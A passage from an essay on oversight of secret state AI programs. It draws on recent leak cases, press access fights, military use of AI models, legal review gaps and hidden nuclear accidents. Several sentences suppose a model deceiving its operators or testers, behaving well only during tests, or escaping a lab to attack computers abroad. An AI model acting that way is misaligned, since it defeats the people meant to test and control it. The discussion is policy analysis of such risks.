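Leak trials are rare. Mark and Scher point out that prosecutors may have to reveal more secrets to win one, the problem the navy faced in 1942, so agencies often prefer to punish leakers by taking away their jobs or clearances. But leakers still risk prison, and the government can find a suspect quickly. The FBI opened an inquiry after *The Washington Post* published classified information on October 31, 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge bars government from ‘wholesale’ search of Washington Post reporter’s seized devices*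 (2026). Ten weeks later, agents arrested Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor's systems administrator with a top-secret clearance. The Justice Department says he printed or copied classified reports, took them out of his secure office and sent them to a reporter.

Perez-Lugones has pleaded not guilty. Polantz and Cole report in *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he ‘mishandled classified information’* that, according to prosecutors, he told investigators he was angry about "recent government activity". At trial, that statement could help show that he acted deliberately, but it would not excuse him. Good intentions also would not excuse an engineer who told a newspaper that a military model was deceiving its operators, since she would have reason to believe that an enemy could exploit the weakness.

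### The search of a reporter's home

On January 14, 2026, FBI agents investigating Perez-Lugones searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Post* reporter who covers the federal workforce. They took her phone, two laptops, a recorder, a hard drive and a watch, and reportedly told her she was not the target. It was the first time the government had searched a journalist's home in a national security leak case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026).

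The devices held far more than Natanson's messages with one contractor; she says she used them to communicate with more than 1,200 confidential government sources. The Justice Department wanted a separate team of its own lawyers to pick out the relevant material. Prosecutors argued that a reporter is subject to a search warrant "like any other citizen", and that officials know better than judges how to handle secrets, according to Stein in *Government appeals order that court will search Post reporter’s devices*.

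Magistrate Judge William Porter ruled in February that the court would do the search itself and that the government must return everything outside the warrant. He refused to order the immediate return of the devices because they might contain top-secret material. He also criticized prosecutors for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act, a 1980 law that limits searches for journalists' materials, when they applied for the warrant. Seth Stern of the Freedom of the Press Foundation thought the order "didn't go far enough", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge says Trump administration can’t search reporter’s devices*.

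The government appealed and lost again in May. Judge Anthony Trenga found the 1980 law protected much of the material, despite its exception for some national security cases, and mentioned the "chilling effects" of such a seizure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Second judge maintains DOJ can’t search data seized from Post reporter* (2026). By then the government had held Natanson's devices for almost four months. The judges protected her other sources from prosecutors, but the court could still search for evidence against Perez-Lugones.

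### Subpoenas, records and press passes

The government has other ways to find a source. In July 2026 the *New York Times* reported on security concerns that had kept President Trump from flying home from Turkey on the new Air Force One. Two days after the first story, prosecutors demanded testimony and phone records from the paper's journalists. They withdrew the demands when Judge Arun Subramanian made clear that he would otherwise cancel them, but the leak investigation continued. NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026) reports that the judge asked how subpoenas issued so soon after publication could be a last resort, as precedent and Justice Department policy require.

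In another case, the journalists had no chance to object because a court had barred LinkedIn from telling them that the government wanted their records. The government sought 18 months of data on their contacts to find out who had revealed a secret military operation. They had published nearly 1,000 stories in that time, and fewer than 5% appeared to be related to the investigation, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records*.

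LinkedIn challenged the order, and on November 10 an appeals court told the trial judge to narrow it. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote that a government's wish to keep its actions unexamined does not give it "the right to silence" (Tameez, 2026, *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists’ records*). But the court refused to cancel the order (Boston 25 News, *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*), so investigators may still get the records that lead to their suspect.

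Officials also control who can enter their buildings. In October 2025 the Pentagon began requiring reporters to accept new rules to keep their passes. The rules suggested that a journalist who asked staff for unapproved information could be considered a security risk. Nearly every major news organization refused, and their reporters handed in their passes. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled for the *New York Times* and found the policy unconstitutional. The Pentagon responded by closing the press offices inside the building and requiring escorts for reporters.

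The White House barred CNN, Politico and MS Now in September. A judge ordered it to let them back in because it had probably denied them a fair process, according to Law360's *White House Must Restore Press Passes To CNN, Others*.

Reporters can investigate a secret program without a press pass, and many of the best stories come from sources outside the building. But daily contact with officials helps them judge whether a tip is plausible and find someone who can confirm it.

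### What reporters have learned about AI at war

In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude, through software made by Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. After the war with Iran began at the end of that month, the *Washington Post* reported that Maven, the targeting system that Google's staff had protested in 2018, now included Claude and had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets in Iran. Both newspapers relied on unnamed people familiar with the work. In March the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces used advanced AI to sort data and said that humans made the final decisions about what to strike.

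Anthropic's court papers revealed when the Pentagon had started using Claude and which limits it rejected, and The Intercept's lawsuit produced the 2025 contracts. But freedom-of-information law exempts properly classified records. Judges can read withheld records in private, but they usually defer to the agency.

This reporting established that American forces used frontier models in combat operations, and roughly what for, but revealed much less about how often the models made mistakes. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. In March the *New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry held American forces responsible and blamed out-of-date target data. Those findings did not settle whether an AI system had contributed to the error, and the targeting records needed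 to find out are secret.

### How long exposure takes

Defenders of state programs can correctly reply that the press has repeatedly exposed secret programs, even without legal protection for its sources. But the stories often came late.

| Secret | Began | Press exposure | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Lai massacre | March 1968 | November 1969 | 20 months | One officer convicted |
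| Bombing of Cambodia | March 1969 | May 1969 | 7 weeks | Officials wiretapped reporters and colleagues; the secret raids went on for a year |
| Warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 | December 2005 | 4 years | Congress approved much of it in 2008 |
| CIA secret prisons | 2002 | November 2005 | Over 3 years | President Bush admitted their existence in 2006 |
| Abuse at Abu Ghraib | Late 2003 | April 2004 | About 6 months | Courts-martial of soldiers |

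These are only the secrets that came out, so they make exposure look faster and more certain than it is. The seven-week case also shows that early exposure may not stop a program. The wiretapping story could have appeared more than a year sooner, but the *New York Times* held it at the government's request. An editor who hears that a secret model is dangerous may agree to a similar delay, particularly in wartime.

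A delay of three or four years might make little difference to a story about a lasting practice, such as running military models without monitoring, because officials could still correct the practice. The delay would matter much more if a laboratory were using each model to build a stronger one. Kokotajlo expects the most dangerous period to be short, and a story published four years late would describe models the laboratory had already replaced. Even the contracts that The Intercept obtained took 14 months to become public.

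Some AI failures would come out sooner than others. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can show a reporter the traces. But a model that deceives its testers inside a closed laboratory leaves no traces outside it, and if the testers don't notice, nobody has anything to leak.

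## Regulators, legislatures and the laws of war as checks on states

Supporters of a state program rely on people with official access, such as legislators, inspectors, weapons testers and military lawyers, to check what reporters cannot see. Regulators are not among these people because much of the law that gives them power over AI companies does not apply to the state.

### Laws that stop at the state

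The EU's AI Act, which gives the European Commission its new powers over AI models, does not apply to AI sold, installed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the AI's purpose, not its owner, so a public hospital has to follow the act but a private contractor's targeting software is exempt. If a developer sells one model to banks and to an army, the act still covers the banks' version, so European testers might find a fault that both versions share. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, which countries outside Europe can join, also excludes national defense.

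In the United States, a state cannot regulate a federal body unless Congress has clearly consented. The rule goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank. In 1976 the Court ruled that Kentucky could not make army bases and federal power plants obtain its air pollution permits. So California could not apply its frontier AI law to a federal laboratory. States also cannot write laws that single out federal contractors. In 2022 the Court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for contractors' workers at Hanford to claim compensation.

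Congress did consent in the case of hazardous waste. A 1976 law made federal sites follow state waste rules, but the government claimed it did not have to pay fines for past violations. Ohio sued over pollution at a federal uranium plant, and in April 1992 the Supreme Court sided with the government because Congress had not explicitly allowed such fines. That October Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which lets states fine federal agencies. In 2014 New Mexico sought $54 million in penalties after a drum of waste from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory burst in an underground storage site.

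State officials can also act before an accident. A federal site needs a permit to store or treat hazardous waste, and state inspectors can enter the site. The president can exempt a site for a year at a time if he finds that the national interest requires it, as Clinton did for the secret Nevada base. Congress has not passed a similar law for AI.

### Overseers inside the government

Federal officials also oversee military and nuclear programs from within. The table covers four overseers that could examine a federal AI program or serve as a model for a body that would.

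| Overseer | What it can compel | Main limit | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony | Slow to enforce against officials | Republicans have run both chambers; Democrats take over in January 2027 |
| Defense Department inspector general | Records and testimony | The defense secretary can stop an inquiry to protect national security, but must tell Congress | Trump dismissed the inspector general |
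| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Documents, witnesses and a public reply from the energy secretary | Cannot order changes | Too few members for a quorum by late 2025 |
| Pentagon's operational testing office | Access to test data | Reports on weapons but cannot block them | Hegseth cut its staff by about half |

The law requires agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed about secret work. But for the most sensitive military programs, the defense secretary can waive the usual reports and brief only the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee.

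Members of the minority party can usually only ask questions. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) gave Hegseth two weeks to explain how a rushed rewrite of the rules on autonomous weapons would prevent friendly fire, but a single senator cannot compel an answer. A committee can subpoena a witness but may wait years for the testimony. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021.

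Inspectors general can still embarrass powerful officials. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of coming airstrikes in Yemen from his personal phone. Hegseth refused an interview, sent a written statement and kept his job.

The testing office matters most for AI because its staff examine weapons under realistic conditions before the military buys them in large numbers. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the administration's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The same article describes a Senate committee's defense bill that would require the office to test AI weapons against enemies who adapt, and would set up a record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The House version leaves more of this to the Pentagon.

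Another part of the Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The people most eager to field these weapons would then do some of the testing. Hegseth is already planning such a command. The officials in charge wrote in a November 30 memo that he "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

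### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the results.

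The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no government auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also contains no promise about the government's own conduct. Four of the eight suppliers of the Pentagon's classified networks (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection) did not sign. An auditor would need security clearances to examine the classified work of those that did.

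Days later Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its first report is due after 120 days, around the start of February 2027, and will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The task force's charter also raises the question of whether AI labs should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times.

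That duty would give the government information about the companies, but it would not tell the public what the government is doing. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Hegseth and Emil Michael, two other members of the Force, run the department that buys the most military AI. At its first meeting, the Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study "model control and accountability", the conservative site RedState reports in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a major supplier to both the government and the companies, sits on that council. The Justice Department's separate AI task force, announced in November, is looking for foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

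### What the new Congress plans to examine

Democrats will control congressional subpoenas when they take over both chambers on January 3, 2027. They have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. New laws will be harder to pass, because most need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them.

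Adam Smith, who is likely to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants senior defense officials to testify in public more often. He also wants to bring back a subcommittee for investigations, according to National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. Those hearings could reach classified AI, but lawmakers may be busy with other issues. The late November entries in Hendrix and Jackson's (2026) tracker, in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, mostly concern Nvidia's chip exports and Trump's part in Huang's return, while others deal with Google's treatment of schools and immigration surveillance.

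If the administration refuses to hand over documents, congressional investigators may turn to companies, which risk more by refusing, according to National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress*. This gives Congress a second way to learn about a classified contract, though Trump's November order to contractors makes it harder to use. Congress would not have this option if the state ran the laboratory itself.

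### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The protocol binds about 175 states, including China, Russia, Britain and nearly all of Europe. Each state decides how to carry out the review and whether to publish it, and few are known to have a regular procedure.

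The United States never joined the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974. Lawyers in each service ask whether a weapon causes needless suffering, whether troops can direct it at military targets, and whether a treaty bans it. The reviewers can be permissive. In 1988 army lawyers concluded that soldiers could lawfully use lasers against people, and a 1995 treaty banned lasers designed to blind.

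These reviews suit a shell better than an AI model. A shell keeps its design, whereas a supplier may retrain a model several times a year, and each version can behave differently. Repeating the review each time would take lawyers and money, and Hegseth is pushing for faster and fewer reviews of at least one class of weapon. In a September memo, he told lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. He also barred the services from repeating a safety review of the same system unless a "material change" creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If the weapon runs on AI, a decision that a software update is not material would therefore rule out another safety review.

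A lot of military AI is not a weapon. Maven, the software that suggested targets in Iran, does not fire anything. Lawyers could call it a method of warfare, but the Pentagon can treat it as an aid to an officer who makes the decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

Even a thorough legal review might approve an unsafe model. The lawyers ask whether troops could use a weapon lawfully, and a model that occasionally deceives its operators might meet that standard.

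### Directive 3000.09

Another Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, deals more directly with safety. It dates from 2012, and the current text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials have to approve certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. According to Gallego's letter, developers have to show that a weapon works as intended, stays within a set area, resists enemy manipulation, and lets people stop it. Safety researchers want much the same from any AI agent.

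The directive also has large gaps. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, so a military version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would fall outside it. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it bans no particular weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that some weapons capable of full autonomy are in service under the looser rules for semi-autonomous ones because policy restricts how troops use them. The department would not say whether particular weapons had gone through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

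In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered Hegseth on June 5 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The Senate committee's bill would put the directive's review process into law, which would stop a defense secretary from dropping it with a memo.

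NSPM-11 usefully requires agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable and controllable, and to develop standard methods for testing it. But it also requires them to prevent any supplier from disabling or materially changing a military system without the government's approval. A developer that found a dangerous fault could warn officials but could not shut the model down on its own. Part of the policy is in a classified annex, and nobody can go to court to enforce any of it.

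Officials can also change the military's approach without telling the public. In April the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets and anticipated that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance is unclassified but not public. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

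### When one state's AI harms another

International law holds a state more strictly responsible for its own laboratory than for a private one. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In 1914 Mexican officers demanded money from a French citizen, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and shot him when he could not pay. A claims commission held Mexico responsible, although nobody had ordered the killing.

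If an agent escaped from a government laboratory and damaged computers abroad, its actions would very probably count as the state's, even if the agent had ignored its orders. A private company's conduct counts as the state's only in special cases, such as when the state directs or controls it. The United States was therefore probably not responsible for what OpenAI's agents did in Australia, but it would have been if a federal laboratory had run them.

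The injured state must still show that the conduct broke a rule of international law. Governments disagree about whether an intrusion into another country's computers breaks one by itself. France and the Netherlands think it can, while Britain denies that any specific rule against it exists. The claim would be stronger if people died.

Enforcement is the main weakness. Individuals cannot bring these claims themselves, so their government has to take up the case. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear it only if both states have accepted its authority, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued over American support for rebels there. The injured government may also depend on the other state for defense or trade.

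States sometimes pay for the damage they cause. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space is liable for the damage it does on the ground, even if the state was not careless. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, about half of what Canada had asked for. No comparable treaty covers AI.

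Victims can also try suing a foreign state in their own country's courts. Italian judges let Luigi Ferrini, whom German forces had deported to forced labor in 1944, sue Germany. In *Germany v. Italy* (2012), the ICJ ruled by 12 votes to three that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. It held that even crimes as grave as these do not remove a state's immunity from foreign courts, but limited this part of the ruling to the acts of armed forces during an armed conflict.

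A peacetime accident might therefore have a different legal outcome. Canada, Britain and the United States deny foreign states immunity for some injuries that occur in the country where the suit is brought. If an American laboratory's model shut down a Canadian ambulance service, the victims' families might be able to sue the United States in Canada, although American law would bar the same claim in American courts.

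Collecting the money would be harder. In 1976 Chilean agents killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador, and his American colleague Ronni Moffitt with a car bomb in Washington. Their families won a judgment of about $5 million against Chile in an American court in 1980, but another court refused to let them seize the assets of Chile's national airline. Chile paid compensation only in the 1990s, after its dictatorship had ended.

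### Which checks could work before any harm

State responsibility and foreign lawsuits apply only after someone has been hurt. The testing office and the senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 have the best chance of stopping an unsafe system earlier, because they examine it before troops use it. But they mainly examine weapons, so they might never see a model that writes code, searches for software flaws or helps train its successor. An unsafe model that behaved well during tests would also pass.

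Congressional committees can act early if an insider tells them about a problem. An inspector general could audit a laboratory before an accident. Both can force officials to explain themselves, but neither can directly order a training run to stop.

The best precedent for regulating a secret AI program is hazardous waste law, because New Mexico can refuse a permit and its officials do not answer to the president. An AI inspector would need a security clearance and technical skill. The president could still exempt a laboratory in wartime, but he would have to sign the exemption and report it to Congress.

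### Oversight in China

As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must review new weapons, but it publishes little about how it does so. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public, which leaves a gap much like the one in the EU's act.

The Chinese Communist Party controls the legislature, the courts and the press, so oversight comes from the Party's own leadership. The Party's discipline inspectors can remove almost anyone, and in January 2026 the authorities put China's most senior general, Zhang Youxia, under investigation. A laboratory director who hid an accident from the leadership would have good reason to fear the inspectors. If the leadership decided to skip a safety test, no one would have the power to overrule it.

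## How long secret nuclear programs hid their accidents

Three plutonium plants had serious accidents between September 11 and October 10, 1957: Rocky Flats in Colorado, Mayak in the Soviet Union and Windscale in England. All three made material for nuclear weapons under secrecy laws and pressure to produce quickly. Enough of their records have since come out to compare what officials knew with what they told the public. The table adds two other American plants, Hanford and Fernald.

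| What happened | When | When the public learned | Years hidden | What broke the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste tank explosion, Mayak | 1957 | 1976 from an exile, 1989 from the government | 19 and 32 | A Soviet émigré, then a change in Soviet politics |
| Reactor fire, Windscale | 1957 | The fire within days, the full inquiry report in 1988 | 30 for the report | A rule that opens old government papers |
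| "Green Run" release, Hanford | 1949 | 1986 | 36 | Records requests |
| Plutonium release in a fire, Rocky Flats | 1957 | 1970 | 12 | Soil tests by independent scientists |
| Illegal waste handling, Rocky Flats | 1980s | 1989 | A few | A raid by the FBI and the environmental regulator |
| Uranium releases, Fernald | From the 1950s | 1984 to 1988 | About 30 | A new leak, then a lawsuit |

### The explosion at Mayak

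Mayak, in the southern Urals, made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Public maps left out the city built for its workers. Moscow kept demanding more bombs in less time, and 17,245 workers received excessive radiation doses between 1948 and 1958, according to the Environment & Society Portal. The plant also poured liquid waste into the Techa River, exposing more than 30,000 people in riverside villages, according to *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023).

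On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste overheated and exploded because its cooling system had failed. The blast threw off the tank's 160-ton concrete lid and released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell near the plant, but the wind carried about a tenth over an area where some 270,000 people lived.

The regional press suggested that the strange colors in the sky were the northern lights. Officials ordered farmers to kill their livestock and bury their crops without telling them why. They evacuated the nearest villages within about two weeks, many others after eight months or more, and the last after almost two years. More than 10,000 people had to leave.

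Inside the program, officials dealt with the accident faster. A government commission blamed the head of the waste-processing plant and its chief engineer for the tank accident, and Mayak's director lost his job. But the punishments didn't end careless waste storage, and Mayak kept putting waste into a shallow lake called Karachay. In 1967 the lake partly dried out, and wind spread radioactive sediment over 1,800 square kilometers, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*.

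News of the explosion leaked abroad quickly but in garbled form. A Copenhagen newspaper wrote of a "catastrophic accident" in April 1958. According to *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a 1977 report by the New Zealand news agency NZPA, the CIA heard a month later from Soviet visitors and staff at the Brussels world's fair. The story reached a wide audience only in November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile in Britain, described it in *New Scientist*. The chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called his account "rubbish".

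Medvedev then looked for evidence in Soviet journals. Scientists had published studies of radioactive plants and animals without saying where they worked, so he used the species to identify the region. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee read more than 150 such articles and agreed that a large contaminated area existed.

Other American experts wrongly doubted that waste had exploded. In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a Los Alamos report requested by the Energy Department, Soran and Stillman (1982) blamed river dumping and acid rain from the plant's chimney. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), a post on the blog Understanding Society, argues that such critics assumed Soviet engineers would apply what they knew, and overlooked how badly managers supervised the plant.

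### Why the CIA kept quiet

In his account for the Environment & Society Portal, Thomas Rabl argues that the United States withheld the CIA's documents to protect the American nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State. A citizens' group obtained 14 of the documents through a records request in 1977, but the agency withheld 15 others.

The CIA's 1978 memo to its director, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*, partly supports Rabl. An advisory panel had suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct exaggerated press stories. The memo advised against it because Americans were arguing about nuclear power and waste storage, and the agency might "get caught in the middle". But the memo also called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event". The CIA seems to have still misunderstood the accident in 1978, which counts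 against Rabl's claim that it had a clear picture by 1960.

Either way, American engineers did not get a warning that was relevant to Hanford, which kept its own high-level waste in underground tanks. In 1990, a year after the Soviet government admitted the explosion, Congress ordered special monitoring of Hanford tanks that might overheat or build up dangerous pressure.

The Soviet Union admitted the 1957 accident in June 1989, in a brief report by its news agency about a dispute over a new nuclear power plant in the region, according to Deseret News' *USSR admits '57 N-blast at weapons plant*. By then, Mikhail Gorbachev had loosened censorship, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had made nuclear safety a public issue. The agency said there had been no casualties and attributed the long silence to the plant being military, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reported.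 Medvedev had estimated hundreds of deaths. Nobody has settled the number, partly because doctors usually can't tell whether radiation caused a cancer.

Even then, information came out gradually. Television officials withheld a medical commission's findings about the region for a year, according to Deseret News' *Was '57 N-blast in Urals worse than Chernobyl's*. Russia passed a compensation law for victims in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

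### The report on the Windscale fire

Windscale belonged to the state-owned Atomic Energy Authority. On October 10, 1957, its staff found uranium fuel burning in one of the two reactors. They had been heating the reactor to release energy stored in its graphite, a routine procedure. Radioactive iodine escaped, and the government banned milk from about 500 square kilometers of farmland, which it could not do without telling people why.

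A committee under William Penney, a physicist who had led the design of Britain's atomic bomb, questioned 37 people and finished its report on October 26, according to *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. So a secret program could investigate itself quickly. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused to publish the report. Britain was trying to persuade the United States to resume sharing nuclear knowledge, and he thought the failings described in the report could ruin the talks, as Richard Wakeford, a journal editor, explains in Davies (2017), *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. A television report, Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), said he also feared that Penney's report would damage public confidence in nuclear power.

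On November 8 Macmillan told Parliament that he was anxious to give "the fullest possible information", and presented a less technical version. One member, Harold Davies, asked for an independent committee to investigate any future accident. Macmillan replied that the real experts all worked for the Authority in one way or another, according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament. Critics of a single AI project fear the same shortage of outside experts.

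The Penney report became public in January 1988, under the rule that opened most government papers after 30 years. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reported that the papers showed American officials had learned the report's contents while the British public had not. Ministers replied that the papers contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire, and that the government had published four policy papers on it within a year (Hansard (1988)). Britain did tell its public far more than the Soviet Union did, but people could not read the original findings about who had failed until 1988.

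Information could also have little effect after it became public. Scientists reported in 1958 that the fire had released polonium, which is highly toxic. The government's radiation protection board began working out what that meant for its recent estimate of the harm only after press reports, and it was still doing so in 1983 (Hansard (1983)). The environmental group Bellona says the board's first estimate, which came 25 years after the fire, included 32 deaths.

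The government never restarted either reactor. In 1959 Parliament created a licensing system for nuclear plants, but it exempted the Authority's own sites.

### A deliberate release at Hanford

In December 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Air Force wanted to practice detecting distant plutonium production from traces in the air. Hanford supplied the traces in an experiment called the Green Run, processing uranium fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 or more and was still highly radioactive. Staff deliberately relaxed some safety procedures, and almost 28,000 curies escaped, according to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office.

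About 8,000 curies of that was radioactive iodine, compared with about 15 curies released by the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned power station in Pennsylvania. According to the National Park Service, rain brought some of the material down on Spokane and Walla Walla, the wind changed direction, and the scientists lost track of the cloud.

The test came to light in 1986, when requests forced the Energy Department to release 19,000 pages of Hanford records. The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford's nuclear mission* describes a long internal debate before the release, and reports that the newspaper's lawyers had to go to court for some of the most sensitive pages that followed. The Energy Department released most of the test report in 1989, and the Air Force declassified more in 1991, according to the antinuclear group WISE. Inquiries by ACHRE,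 a presidential committee on radiation experiments, helped bring out further parts.

Officials had also kept quiet about other Hanford emissions in the early 1950s. The Atomic Energy Commission judged that "nothing was to be gained by informing the public", according to a document quoted by The Washington Post, and it did not have to defend that judgment to anyone living downwind.

### Rocky Flats and Fernald

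The chemical company Dow ran the Rocky Flats plant near Denver for the government, shaping plutonium into the cores of nuclear bombs. On September 11, 1957, plutonium in a sealed work cabinet caught fire, and the flames burned through the filters that kept plutonium out of the outside air. Officials told reporters that no significant contamination had spread.

Another plutonium fire broke out in May 1969, fueled by the plastic and fiberboard that shielded the work cabinets. Dow had not removed that hazard in the 12 years since the earlier fire. Some Colorado scientists did not trust the official assurances, so they tested soil outside the fence and found plutonium. They didn't need a clearance or a leaked document because the plutonium had blown onto public land. The Atomic Energy Commission then explained that much of it had come from leaking waste drums and some from the 1957 fire.

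Two decades later, another part of the government exposed the plant. The Energy Department had long maintained that hazardous-waste law did not cover its weapons plants, but in 1984 a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that it did. The Environmental Protection Agency and the FBI could then investigate violations there as crimes. On June 6, 1989, dozens of their agents got through the gate at Rocky Flats by arranging a meeting about a supposed terrorist threat, then searched the plant.

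Rockwell, which had run the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Grand jurors also wanted to charge individual managers and Energy Department officials, but prosecutors refused, and a judge kept most of the evidence sealed. The plant stopped plutonium work a few months after the raid and never resumed it.

The Fernald uranium plant in Ohio released well over 100 tons of uranium dust during its lifetime. Officials found uranium in nearby wells in 1981 but did not tell the families who used them until 1984, after a dust leak had drawn attention to the plant. Neighbors sued the operator, National Lead of Ohio, in January 1985.

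The government defended the company by arguing that the company had followed official instructions, and in 1988 it acknowledged that its own officials had known about the releases for decades and had chosen not to pay for repairs. The next year it settled for $78 million in taxpayers' money, which funded medical checks for thousands of neighbors. The suit cost the operator little, but it forced the government to disclose facts that no inspection had made public. Revelations like these also led Congress to create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988.

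### Private companies that hid dangers

Companies have kept secrets just as long without any power to classify them. In 1935 the president of Raybestos, which made asbestos brake linings, wrote to a lawyer at another asbestos company, "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The letter became public through lawsuits in 1977, 42 years later. In 1963 the top lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine is addictive. A paralegal copied thousands of the company's documents, and newspapers published the contents in 1994.

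Nuclear power companies have hidden accidents too. In 2007 Tokyo Electric Power admitted that an uncontrolled nuclear reaction had probably occurred during maintenance at its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1978. In 2002 it had admitted falsifying inspection records. An inspector who had worked for a contractor reported the falsification to the Japanese regulator in 2000. The regulator gave his name to the company and took two years to make the matter public.

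Those delays of 42, 31 and 28 years look similar to the ones at the weapons plants, but classification may still make a difference. The tobacco and asbestos companies were hiding research and opinions about diseases that develop slowly. A company could not have moved 10,000 people out of their homes without explaining why.

Three Mile Island is a closer comparison because it was also a reactor accident, and a government-appointed commission investigated it, as the Penney committee had investigated Windscale. The commission published its full report after seven months, whereas the British public waited 30 years for Penney's. Americans in 1979 expected more openness than Britons did in 1957, but Macmillan also had legal means of keeping Penney's report secret, while the owner of Three Mile Island had none for the commission's.

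### Secrecy, ownership and haste

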